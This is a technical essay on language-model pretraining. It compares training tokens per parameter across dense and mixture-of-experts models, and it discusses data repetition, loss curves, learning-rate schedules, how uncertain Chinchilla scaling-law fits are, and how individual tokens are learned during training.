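The table takes its figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for OLMo-1B from Springer and colleagues. Most of the others come from the developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's token count comes from *K2-Horizon*, and its sizes come from DeepSeek's figures for V3.2, a later version of the same model.

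| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | all | 15 trillion | 37 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.03 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,870 | 1,870 |
| OLMo-1B | about 1 billion | all | 3 trillion | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
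| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.59 billion | all | 10.5 trillion | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 billion | all | 21.9 trillion | 630 | 630 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion (target) | 195 | 1,670 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,310 |
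| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 32.1 billion | 3.83 billion | 10.5 trillion | 327 | 2,740 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 585 | 4,700 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |

Three of the largest mixture-of-experts models were trained on between 16 and 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20. This isn't evidence that they are compute-optimal, because the Chinchilla ratio assumes that every added parameter increases the compute needed for each token. Adding experts while the router still picks the same number adds almost no compute per token, so the compute-optimal ratio is different. The high ratios of tokens to active parameters don't prove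 overtraining either, but they are consistent with its usual purpose of making the model cheap to run.

The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenisers. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokeniser. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenisers its developers compared. Developers also differ in which training stages they count. The K2 Team's figure in the table excludes about 1.9 trillion tokens of later "mid-training" on more carefully chosen text and longer passages. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens include the stages in which it lengthened V4-Pro's passages to a million tokens.

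More tokens do not guarantee a better model, even when they come from the same dataset. *EMO* (2026) reports that a mixture of experts with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did better after 1 trillion tokens than OLMoE, an earlier open model, did after 5 trillion tokens of the same data. *EMO* attributes this partly to changes in the network design. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. It lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, but gives no token count.

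In two of the reports, developers set the length of the run by the time available, before they had seen its loss curve. Solar Open's developers had 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months. They calculated that a model with about 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would be feasible. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The model's developers had about 70 days on 512 of the same chips, so they treated the resulting compute as a fixed budget and designed the model to fit.

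### How often developers read each source

To work out how often a training run repeated its data, a reader needs the size of each source and its mixture weight, which is the share of training tokens that comes from it. The total token count is not enough. Hoffmann and colleagues published the weight and number of passes for each of Chinchilla's sources, so a source's approximate size is its weight times the 1.4 trillion training tokens, divided by its passes.

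| Source | Share of training tokens | Passes | Implied size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb, the main web collection | 45% | 1.24 | 510 billion |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 | 560 billion |
| C4, cleaned web pages | 10% | 0.77 | 180 billion |
| News | 10% | 0.21 | 670 billion |
| GitHub | 4% | 0.13 | 430 billion |
| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 | 4 billion |

The sources total about 2.35 trillion tokens, so Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens amounted to only 0.6 of a pass over the collection, although some text was repeated several times. If the sampling exhausted each source before starting it again, about 130 billion of the training tokens, or 9 per cent, were repeats, and nearly half the collection was never used. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the collection but supplied 1 per cent of the training text, while GitHub makes up 18 per cent and supplied 4 per cent. Developers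 also choose weights for what they want the model to do, so a low weight does not necessarily mean that a source is poor.

The number of passes grows with the length of the run. With the same sources and weights, a run of 15 trillion tokens would make 13 passes over MassiveWeb and 36 over Wikipedia. Repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for only a few passes, so developers who want such long runs need a much larger collection.

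DeepSeek reports a corpus of "more than 32T tokens" for V4, and it trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. If the corpus figure counts only distinct text, both models made about one pass over it on average. That average could still include some sources that were read five times and others that were hardly read at all. If the corpus figure already includes repeats of some sources, the true average number of passes is higher.

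Newer runs also change the dataset weights during training, so a full list of weights from one point would not describe the whole run. Motif 3's mixture grew from 19 datasets to 57, and its weights changed at every step. LLM-jp-4 trained on a broad mixture for 6.3 trillion tokens and then on one with more mathematics and code for 4.2 trillion. A document in both mixtures can appear twice even if neither phase repeats anything.

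Synthetic text makes it hard to define a repeat. The K2 Team's pretraining collection includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and some of the collection's datasets contain rewritten versions of existing material. A web page and its rewrite count as two texts, although the model is trained on much of the same information twice. "Roughly one pass" therefore fairly describes the totals, but it doesn't mean that a model was trained on each fact or passage only once.

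### The slope of the loss at the end

The K2 Team published its training logs, so readers can check whether the loss was still falling for these models. The largest model's pretraining had two phases. In the second, the loss averaged 1.10 nats over the first 100 steps, fell to 1.01 by step 50,000, and averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 of 240,000 steps. The last 190,000 steps covered 6.4 trillion tokens, so the loss fell by roughly 0.005 nats per trillion tokens. Because the published values have only two decimals, the rate could be anything from 0.003 to 0.006.

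The late improvement in loss would be nearly invisible on a graph. The usual fluctuation is about 0.012 nats, since a one-step jump from 0.89 to 1.07 in the first phase was about 15 times as large. At the late rate of improvement, the trend in the loss takes about 2.5 trillion tokens to fall that far.

The loss still fell faster than the corrected Chinchilla formula would suggest. Between 8.7 trillion tokens (step 50,000) and 15.1 trillion, the formula predicts a drop of 0.007 nats, but the measured drop was 0.03. The formula was fitted to other networks trained on other text, which may partly explain the difference. The second phase had also begun with a new data mixture, and the model was probably still adapting to it.

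Changes of mixture also make the level of the loss misleading. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase, after 7 trillion tokens, and 0.98 at the end of pretraining. The model had not become worse, but the second mixture had more web text and less source code, which is usually easier to predict. Both values are also far below 1.82 nats, the irreducible loss E in the corrected Chinchilla formula, so this text must have a lower entropy than DeepMind's. An estimate of E from one collection of text therefore can't be used as a lower limit for the loss on another. The loss graph in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* is helpful because it is unsmoothed and marks where the mixture changes.

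The slope of the loss curve also depends on the learning rate. The K2 Team kept the rate at its peak until pretraining ended, so the loss finished higher than it would have after a decay. The team then averaged the parameters of four late checkpoints and went on to mid-training, where it lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over the first 1.1 trillion tokens. During that stage the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65, about thirty times as fast per token as at the end of pretraining. The lower learning rate and the new text both contributed to the fall, but readers can't tell from the log how much was due to each. DeepSeek lowered V4's learning rate only near the end of the run. The last part of such a curve partly reflects the schedule, so extending it would poorly predict the effect of training on more text.

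The shape of a loss curve also doesn't show how close a model is to its size limit. Four of the K2 models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided, although the smallest model had over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the dense 32-billion model about 630. Dividing by the final value only forces the curves to meet at the end. *K2-Horizon* attributes the earlier agreement to scaling the training settings together. The Chinchilla formula predicts something similar for dense models, because its data term depends only on the number of tokens. A small model's loss falls along almost the same curve as a large one's, but towards a higher limit.

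Logs also record training that the token counts leave out. When the loss jumps and doesn't recover, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard everything after it. For the 7-billion-parameter K2 model, the longest rollback discarded about 440 billion tokens of training, more than GPT-3's entire run. The final model keeps nothing from the discarded steps, so training on their text again doesn't count as a second pass. But those steps still used compute, so 6ND understates the total the team used.

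### Models without published figures

Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model by counting the parameters in the files. Readers have to trust the reported token count unless the developer also releases the data and logs, as the K2 Team did. Developers have not disclosed sizes, token counts or passes for the leading closed models of 2026, so any statement about how far they trained those models is an inference from open models and scaling laws.

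It is fairly safe to infer that closed developers also stop training while the loss is still falling, because they too have limited compute and deadlines, and in the fitted formulas fresh text always lowers the loss a little further. It is less safe to infer that they make a single pass through their text, which makes sense only while text is plentiful relative to compute. A developer with 10²⁷ operations of compute, about a hundred times V4-Pro's budget, and a collection the size of DeepSeek's could use all that compute in one pass only by training a model with some 5 trillion active parameters, which would be very expensive to serve. The developer would probably prefer to repeat its better sources or generate more synthetic text, and outsiders could not tell which it had done.

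## Estimating how far a finished run is from its limits

A developer who keeps the logs and checkpoints of a finished run can estimate how much more training would lower the loss. The loss curve alone is a poor guide, partly because its long tail looks level on linear axes. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, the second half of Chinchilla's training text lowered the loss by only 0.022 nats, although unlimited further text would have removed another 0.075 nats. Logarithmic axes turn a power law into a straight line, which is easier to extend, but this works only after subtracting the loss that the curve is approaching, which is what the developer wants to find.

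### How the learning rate shapes the curve

The end of a loss curve also depends on how developers lower the learning rate. The cosine schedule lowers it gradually from the end of warm-up to the end of the run. In the form given by *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the rate at step t after warm-up is

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\min}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

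where T_w is the length of the warm-up and T is the planned length of the run. The minimum is often zero. In that case the rate averages only 0.8 per cent of its peak over the last tenth of the schedule, so the parameters hardly move. The loss levels off however much the model could still learn. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, warn that a decaying learning rate gives the appearance of convergence for this reason.

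The warmup-stable-decay schedule distorts the loss curve differently. It holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. The loss is often fairly flat during the constant phase and drops sharply once the decay begins. *Through the River* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to judge a model, or forecast its final loss, before the decay.

Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explains the drop in loss by comparing the loss landscape to a deep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the parameters move quickly downstream but also bounce between the valley's steep sides, which keeps the loss high. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the parameters settle near the river.

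Suppose the loss rises as hx²/2 with the distance x from the river, and random noise of variance s² disturbs each gradient. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate λ, the bouncing adds about λs²/4 to the loss. Halving the learning rate halves this excess, but it also halves the parameters' speed along the river. When the rate falls to zero, the loss therefore drops as the excess disappears, then plateaus because the parameters have stopped moving. This plateau can occur anywhere along the river. The river valley is a conjecture about real networks, though it fits the loss curves that developers see.

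The drop in loss from lowering the learning rate can be as large as the quantity a developer is trying to measure. In *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, a constant learning rate ended with a training loss of 3.188, while lowering the rate over the last 20 per cent of the run gave 3.125, the same as a cosine schedule. The difference of 0.063 nats is close to Chinchilla's whole remaining data term.

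The other results are less consistent. A 30 per cent decay gave a loss of 3.172, and a 10 per cent decay gave 3.234, which is worse than no decay at all. *IMU-1* suggests that the short decay left the model undertrained, but undertraining would not explain why the model did worse than with a constant learning rate. All five losses are multiples of 1/64 of a nat, apart from rounding, so the log probably stored them at low precision. Some of the differences may be noise.

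Developers often also change the training text while the learning rate decays, as the K2 Team did in mid-training, and the loss curve doesn't show how much each change contributed. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss to better text, but the learning rate was falling to zero in the same phase.

### Restarting from before the decay

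Continuing a run past its planned end would show directly how much more the model could improve. This is awkward after a cosine schedule because the learning rate is already close to its minimum. The developer has to raise it again, and on Wen's account the bouncing would return and push the loss up before any progress became visible.

With warmup-stable-decay, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed. Wen describes the constant-rate run as a main branch that could in principle continue indefinitely. At any point the developer can copy the current checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate to get a finished model, and keep training the main branch. The developers of IMU-1 adopted the schedule partly because they could train an undecayed checkpoint on additional text without starting from scratch.

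*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a worked case. For each of eight configurations, the experimenters took the constant-rate checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text and resumed from there. They multiplied the peak rate by

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{decay steps completed}}{\text{total decay steps}}}$$

which halves the rate in the first quarter of the decay and brings it to zero at the end. The decay lasted about 20 per cent as many steps as the training before it. They then reported the lowest held-out loss at any checkpoint during the decay as the "final converged loss". This is a reasonable way to compare configurations, but the figure depends on when the decay began and how long it lasted. It does not estimate what unlimited training would achieve.

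Two decayed copies of the same main branch are more informative than one. Suppose that a developer takes one copy after D/2 tokens and another after D, both on fresh text from an unchanged mixture, and lowers the learning rate of each in the same way. The copies have the same size term and the same E, so under the Chinchilla formula their losses differ only in the data term. The part of it that remains after D tokens is

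$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=\frac{L(N,D/2)-L(N,D)}{2^{\beta}-1}$$

This calculation requires β but not an estimate of the entropy. With the corrected β of 0.3658, the remaining data term is 3.5 times the improvement from the last doubling of the text. With the original unrounded value of 0.2849, it is 4.6 times. If the last doubling improved the loss by 0.022 nats, the remaining data term would therefore be 0.075 or 0.10 nats, depending on which β is used.

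### When to call a model converged

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on a very small model in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained 168 models, mostly mixtures of experts, on 130 billion tokens each, and treated the final loss as the converged loss in their main analysis. In an appendix called "On Convergence, or Lack Thereof", they explain why this was only an approximation. They argue that convergence has a clear meaning when further training brings no improvement even on a logarithmic scale of tokens, or when it raises the loss on held-out text. None of their models had reached either point.

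Clark and colleagues then trained their smallest model, a dense network with 15 million parameters, for a million steps instead of 250,000. That is about 524 billion tokens, or 35,000 per parameter. The longer run had its own cosine schedule, so the comparison is between two finished runs. The longer run's validation loss was 0.05 nats lower. A version with 512 experts improved by 0.07 nats. They conclude that for large and complex text collections "convergence is not a proper criteria", and they recommend comparing models at a fixed number of tokens.

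The result is also a rough check on the formula, because Hoffmann's group at DeepMind used the same text collection. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts an improvement of 0.071 nats from this fourfold increase in text, but the measured improvement was 0.05. Sardana and colleagues found that the formula also overestimates the improvement for very long runs.

A model can still be improving when it is close to its size limit. If β is 0.3658, a loss reduction of 0.05 nats from quadrupling the text leaves a data term of about 0.08 nats. In the formula, a model of this size has a size term of about 1.5 nats, so its final loss would be only about 2 per cent above its size limit. Kaplan and colleagues associated that margin with training to convergence. The estimate is rough because the model has 15 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model in the Chinchilla fit. Still,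 it explains how one researcher could call this model converged and another could say that it was "still far from having saturated".

Some researchers use an automatic rule to stop training. Ivgi and colleagues trained models with between 12,000 and 85 million parameters to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia. They stopped a run when the loss on held-out text had not improved for 1,500 consecutive steps, a number known as the patience. The losses of the smaller models lay very close to a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic axes. Several runs stopped with a loss above the line. When they increased the patience, the loss fell much further, to the value the line predicted.

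Ivgi and colleagues raised the patience to 7,500 steps for the largest model, a version of Google's BERT-Base, because its loss curve has many long plateaus followed by further improvement. With a patience of 1,500 steps, the model would have counted as converged during one of these plateaus. Even with the longer patience, it finished slightly above the line, and they suspected that it was still undertrained.

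A scaling law can therefore reveal that a run stopped too early, but only if the other runs did not. If the same rule had cut every run short by a similar proportion, the points could still have formed a clean line, but at too high a loss. These experiments also differ from modern pretraining because the models filled in gaps instead of predicting the next token, and trained only on Wikipedia.

### Splitting the final loss

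To estimate the distance to all the limits at once, a developer needs a scaling law for the same text, tokeniser and network design as the finished run. The developer trains a series of smaller models, varying the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) separately, and fits the Chinchilla formula to their final losses. The developer then puts the finished run's N and D into the formula to get its size term and data term, which add up to the reducible loss. Subtracting the irreducible loss, E, from the run's measured loss should give the same number. If it does not, the law does not describe that run well.

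Porian and colleagues calculated that a set of smaller runs with constant learning rates took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, about half as many as a set with cosine schedules, because a single constant-rate run gives a usable loss at every training length. But these losses are higher than they would be after a learning-rate decay, so a scaling law fitted to them would misjudge the limits of a run that ended with one.

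Poorly chosen training settings can also spoil the fit. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to the best loss at each compute budget. When they had tuned the optimiser for every model size, the curve correctly predicted the loss of 2.943 nats that a 901-million-parameter model reached on a larger budget than any in the fit. In their other experiments, the same kind of curve extrapolated poorly. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-tuned runs.

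Even with good runs, the estimate is sensitive to the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues to four decimal places, recovered from comments in the original paper's source file. The table shows the results for Chinchilla using these constants and the corrected ones, with losses in nats per token.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
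| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Data term's share of the reducible loss | 63% | 48% |
| Loss above size limit | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Predicted gain from doubling the text | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits give similar values for the size term but different values for almost everything that depends on E and β. Both come from the same set of DeepMind experiments, and their predicted losses differ by less than 3 per cent, but the reducible loss is 45 per cent larger in the original fit.

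A loss curve that approaches a low floor slowly looks much like one that approaches a higher floor more quickly. Between 5 billion and 50 billion tokens, the sum of E and the data term differs between the two fits by at most about 0.01 nats, which is roughly the accuracy with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the published graph. At 1.4 trillion tokens the difference is 0.06 nats, and with unlimited text it would be 0.12. No single run in the lower range could show which fit is right, but all 240 runs together are strong evidence for the corrected one.

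The corrected value of E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is under 2 per cent of E but about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. If Chinchilla's loss were exactly 1.974 nats, its reducible loss would be between about 0.10 and 0.22 nats, allowing two standard errors either way. This range also assumes that the Chinchilla formula has the right shape. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula with a different shape and got a far lower estimate of the irreducible loss.

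Developers can make many decisions without knowing the loss floor. The two fits differ by less than 0.01 nats on the benefit of doubling Chinchilla's training text, but by 0.07 nats on the benefit of unlimited text. The estimates are therefore much more reliable for deciding whether to pay for another trillion tokens than for judging how close the model is to the floor.

### Many laws for the same runs

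The corrected fit replaced a flawed one, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that even careful fitting may not be enough. The usual procedure starts an optimisation algorithm from many combinations of the five constants and keeps the result with the smallest fitting error. It does not show how much better the best possible fit would be, or whether very different constants would fit the runs equally well.

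They tested the procedure on four published ladders of 81 to 149 runs each: one from the Chinchilla experiments, one from Meta's work on Llama 3, a set of Apple models, and Delphi, an open collection of training runs. For each ladder they fitted the Chinchilla formula from 3,125 starting points, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues had done. They then searched for other sets of constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute budget, with 20 tokens per parameter.

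The compute these fits predicted for reaching a given target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The search for extreme fits was not exhaustive, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

Describing Chinchilla itself from the Chinchilla ladder requires extrapolating by roughly 300 times. The largest of the ladder's 123 runs used 3 × 10²¹ operations, and 300 times that is about one and a half times the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

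The disagreement looks smaller when measured in loss. By the corrected formula, 14 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.06 nats, and 146 times by about 0.09. Fits can therefore disagree by a factor of 14 or more in compute while their predicted losses differ by only a few hundredths of a nat. But at Chinchilla's scale, the reduction from 14 times the compute is 38 per cent of the reducible loss, and the reduction from 146 times is 59 per cent.

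Part of the spread comes from the optimisation algorithm rather than the data. To measure that part, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how good the best fit is. They rewrite the formula so that increasing any constant raises the predicted loss for every run in the ladder. The predictions at the lowest and highest constants in a range then bound all the predictions in between. If even the most favourable predictions within those bounds fit worse than a set of constants already found, the search discards the range. Otherwise it splits the range in two and repeats the test.

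By this standard, the usual procedure left a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum, depending on the ladder. Using more starting points usually narrowed the spread of predictions. For Llama 3, however, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

Better optimisation might not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with ten noisy data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were within 1 per cent of the minimum but whose compute predictions differed by a factor of 75. They designed the example to be ambiguous, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. For the real ladders, calculating a guaranteed range of predictions from nearly perfect fits would have taken more computing power than they had, so it is unknown how much of the 14-to-146-fold spread would remain.

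A fitted law can still extrapolate well. Held and colleagues (2026), who produced the Delphi runs, trained seven larger models to check predictions up to 300 times beyond the fit, and their headline claim is that the laws held. Of the many fits that agree with the small runs, one may also agree with the large ones, but the developer cannot tell which without doing the large runs.

*Ambiguous Fits* gives no range of E for the four ladders, and it treats E as a fitted constant without interpreting it as the entropy of the text. However, E is the loss the formula predicts for unlimited parameters and text, a much longer extrapolation than a factor of 300. There is no reason to expect it to be better determined than the predictions Mlodozeniec and Frei tested. The standard error of 0.03 nats is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty in E.

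### The gap as distance from a perfect predictor

If E were exactly the entropy of the text, Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157 nats would equal the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a perfect predictor given the same preceding text.

The gap looks modest per token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 nats is equivalent to choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens, and the perfect predictor's 1.817 nats is equivalent to choosing among 6.2. On a geometric average, the perfect predictor would give the actual next token a probability 17 per cent higher than Chinchilla does.

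Over a passage, the differences add up. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. If P is the true distribution over passages of T tokens and Q is the model's, the divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{n=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<n})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where x_{<n} stands for the tokens before position n. At 0.157 nats per token, 1,000 tokens come to 157 nats. On the same logarithmic average, the perfect predictor would give a real passage of that length a probability about 10⁶⁸ times as high as Chinchilla's. With the original fit's 0.227 nats, the factor would be about 10⁹⁹.

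Such factors are so large partly because any given passage of 1,000 tokens is extremely improbable. Even the perfect predictor would give a typical one a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸⁹, and Chinchilla would give it about 10⁻⁸⁵⁷. A reader who wants a plausible next word may never notice the difference, but a statistical test would detect it quickly. Suppose someone who knew the true probabilities had to decide whether a passage came from the real source or from the model. On real text, the evidence for the real source would grow by an average of 0.157 nats per token and reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 29 tokens.

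The average divergence also limits how wrong the model can be about the next token. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in the probability of any set of possible next tokens, averaged over real text, is at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is 28 percentage points. The true average error may be much smaller. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because no error in a probability can be that large.

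All of these figures apply to human-written text. When the model generates a passage, its earlier output becomes part of the context, and it may reach contexts that are rare in its training text. Its divergence in those contexts could be larger or smaller than 0.157 nats per token, and we can't infer it from the loss on human writing.

They also depend on treating E as the entropy. For a measured loss L and a true entropy H, the actual divergence is

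$$L-H=(L-E)+(E-H)$$

The estimated reducible loss, L − E, is the model's distance from perfect prediction only if E equals H. If transformers have some shortcoming that neither more parameters nor more text would remove, the fit would include it in E. E would then be higher than H, and the model would be further from perfect than the estimate suggests. A fit can also put E too low, which makes the model look worse than it is. Over 1,000 tokens, two standard errors in E alone amount to 60 nats in either direction, so even the corrected fit can only place the reducible loss at roughly 100 to 220 nats.

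A better model gives a lower bound on the gap without any extrapolation. The entropy of a text is at most the best available model's loss on that text, so a worse model's divergence is at least the difference between the two losses. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on The Pile is therefore a lower bound on Gopher's avoidable loss, unless Chinchilla had trained on some of the test passages. Kim and colleagues' ensembles give a similar bound for the single models they outperformed. This method can't measure how far the best model is from perfect, because there is no better model to compare it with.

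An average also doesn't show where the errors are. A gap of 0.157 nats per token could come from a small error on every token or from large errors on a few tokens.

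## Finding which predictions a model has not yet learned

The average gap is a weighted sum over contexts, where a context is the text that comes before a token and its weight is how often it occurs. The divergence in any context is zero or more. So if a group of contexts makes up a share p of the text, the average divergence within the group is at most

$$\frac{\text{average gap}}{p}$$

and it gets that high only if the model is perfect everywhere else. For Chinchilla's estimated gap of 0.157 nats, contexts that make up half the text can have an average divergence of at most 0.314 nats per token. For one context in 10,000 the limit is 1,570 nats, which would mean giving the right token a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸². Even uniform guessing costs at most 10.8 nats, so the limit is no constraint at all.

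One in 10,000 contexts in Chinchilla's training comes to 140 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, which could be all the training text on some technical subject. If the model guessed uniformly in all of those contexts, its average loss would rise by at most 0.0011 nats, about a thirtieth of the standard error of E.

Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities for a given context, so researchers can't directly measure how far a model's predictions diverge from them. They can instead track the loss on individual tokens during training, or check whether separately trained models agree.

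### Learning curves of single tokens

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter network five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of text. Each run covered 33 billion tokens, or about six and a half passes over a dataset of 5.1 billion. They recorded the loss on the same million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run.

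The average loss fell smoothly, apart from one brief rise in one run, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly. For example, in a passage about the software fastlane, the loss on the token "lane" after "fast" rose markedly partway through training.

These rises and falls were largely the same in every run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves. Each run used the text in a different order, so the passages in particular batches can't explain the similarity. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some predictions only after it has learned others.

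In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced one such reversal to its cause in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They used sentences of the form "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32 per cent of cases, well below chance. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further runs all had the same dip in accuracy.

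The cause lay in the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Some heads learned early to copy a repeated name, but the head that suppresses that name in the finished model developed later. Copying probably helps in most text, which would explain why the average improved while this prediction got worse. When Dahiya and Blondin put the mature suppressing head into the early models, they got 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that training eventually brought.

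Chang and colleagues also tested which features of a token and its context predict its learning curve. The table gives the share of variation their regressions explain.

| | Token frequency alone | Plus probability given the previous four tokens | All six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model learns the token | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| Final loss | 27% | 59% | 61% |
| Variation late in the run | 25% | 30% | 32% |
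| Variation between runs | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Rises in loss ("forgetting") | 8% | 23% | 27% |

Models learn common tokens earlier and more stably, and they are less likely to forget a token that the previous four tokens make probable. They learn predictions that follow a long context slightly later, and those predictions vary more. Most of the variation in forgetting remains unexplained.

The loss on a single token is an imperfect sign of learning. Chang and colleagues count a token as learned when its loss first falls halfway from chance to its lowest value, so a token that hardly improves can count as learned very early. Loss can also rise as the model improves, because the token that came next may have been an unlikely one, and a better model would give it a lower probability.

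At a larger scale, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted a step to each token's loss:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right]$$

Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss on token i steps down by Δ around time τ, and λ sets how abrupt the step is. The step comes early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, so the average loss falls more and more slowly. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average step, keeping only the times, and still reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. The steps came earliest for general web text, books and papers, and latest for reasoning and code. They also came late for rare tokens and for tokens that need a long context.

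The typical step was about 0.8 nats, which allows a rough estimate of how many tokens a model is still learning to predict when its average loss falls slowly. Late in its pretraining, the largest K2 model improved by about 0.005 nats per trillion training tokens. If it learned in similar steps, it learned to predict about one token in 160 over each trillion training tokens. Chinchilla's remaining data term of 0.075 nats would similarly correspond to about 9 per cent of tokens not yet learned. These are order-of-magnitude figures, because the models and texts differ and some losses rise. Fitting a step also assumes that each token has one main transition, so gradual learning may be more common than the fits suggest.

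### Disagreement between models

If two models' probabilities for the same set of next tokens differ by 20 percentage points, at least one model is off by 10 points or more. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because models trained on the same text can share an error.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this disagreement in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting values. For five seeds at each size, they calculated the average divergence between two models' predictions:

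$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_{s}p_{\theta}(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta}(s\mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s\mid c)}\right]$$

where c is a context, s a possible next token, and θ and θ′ two models that differ only in their seed. Disagreement went through four phases:

| Training steps | Disagreement | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Come to match overall token frequencies, whatever the context |
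| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, so the models moved closer to the truth during the third phase, even as they moved further from each other. Suppose the true probability of a word is 0.9 and two models both start at 0.5. They agree, and each has a divergence of 0.368 nats from the truth. If one moves to 0.99 and the other to 0.75, they no longer agree, but their divergences from the truth fall to 0.144 and 0.072 nats.

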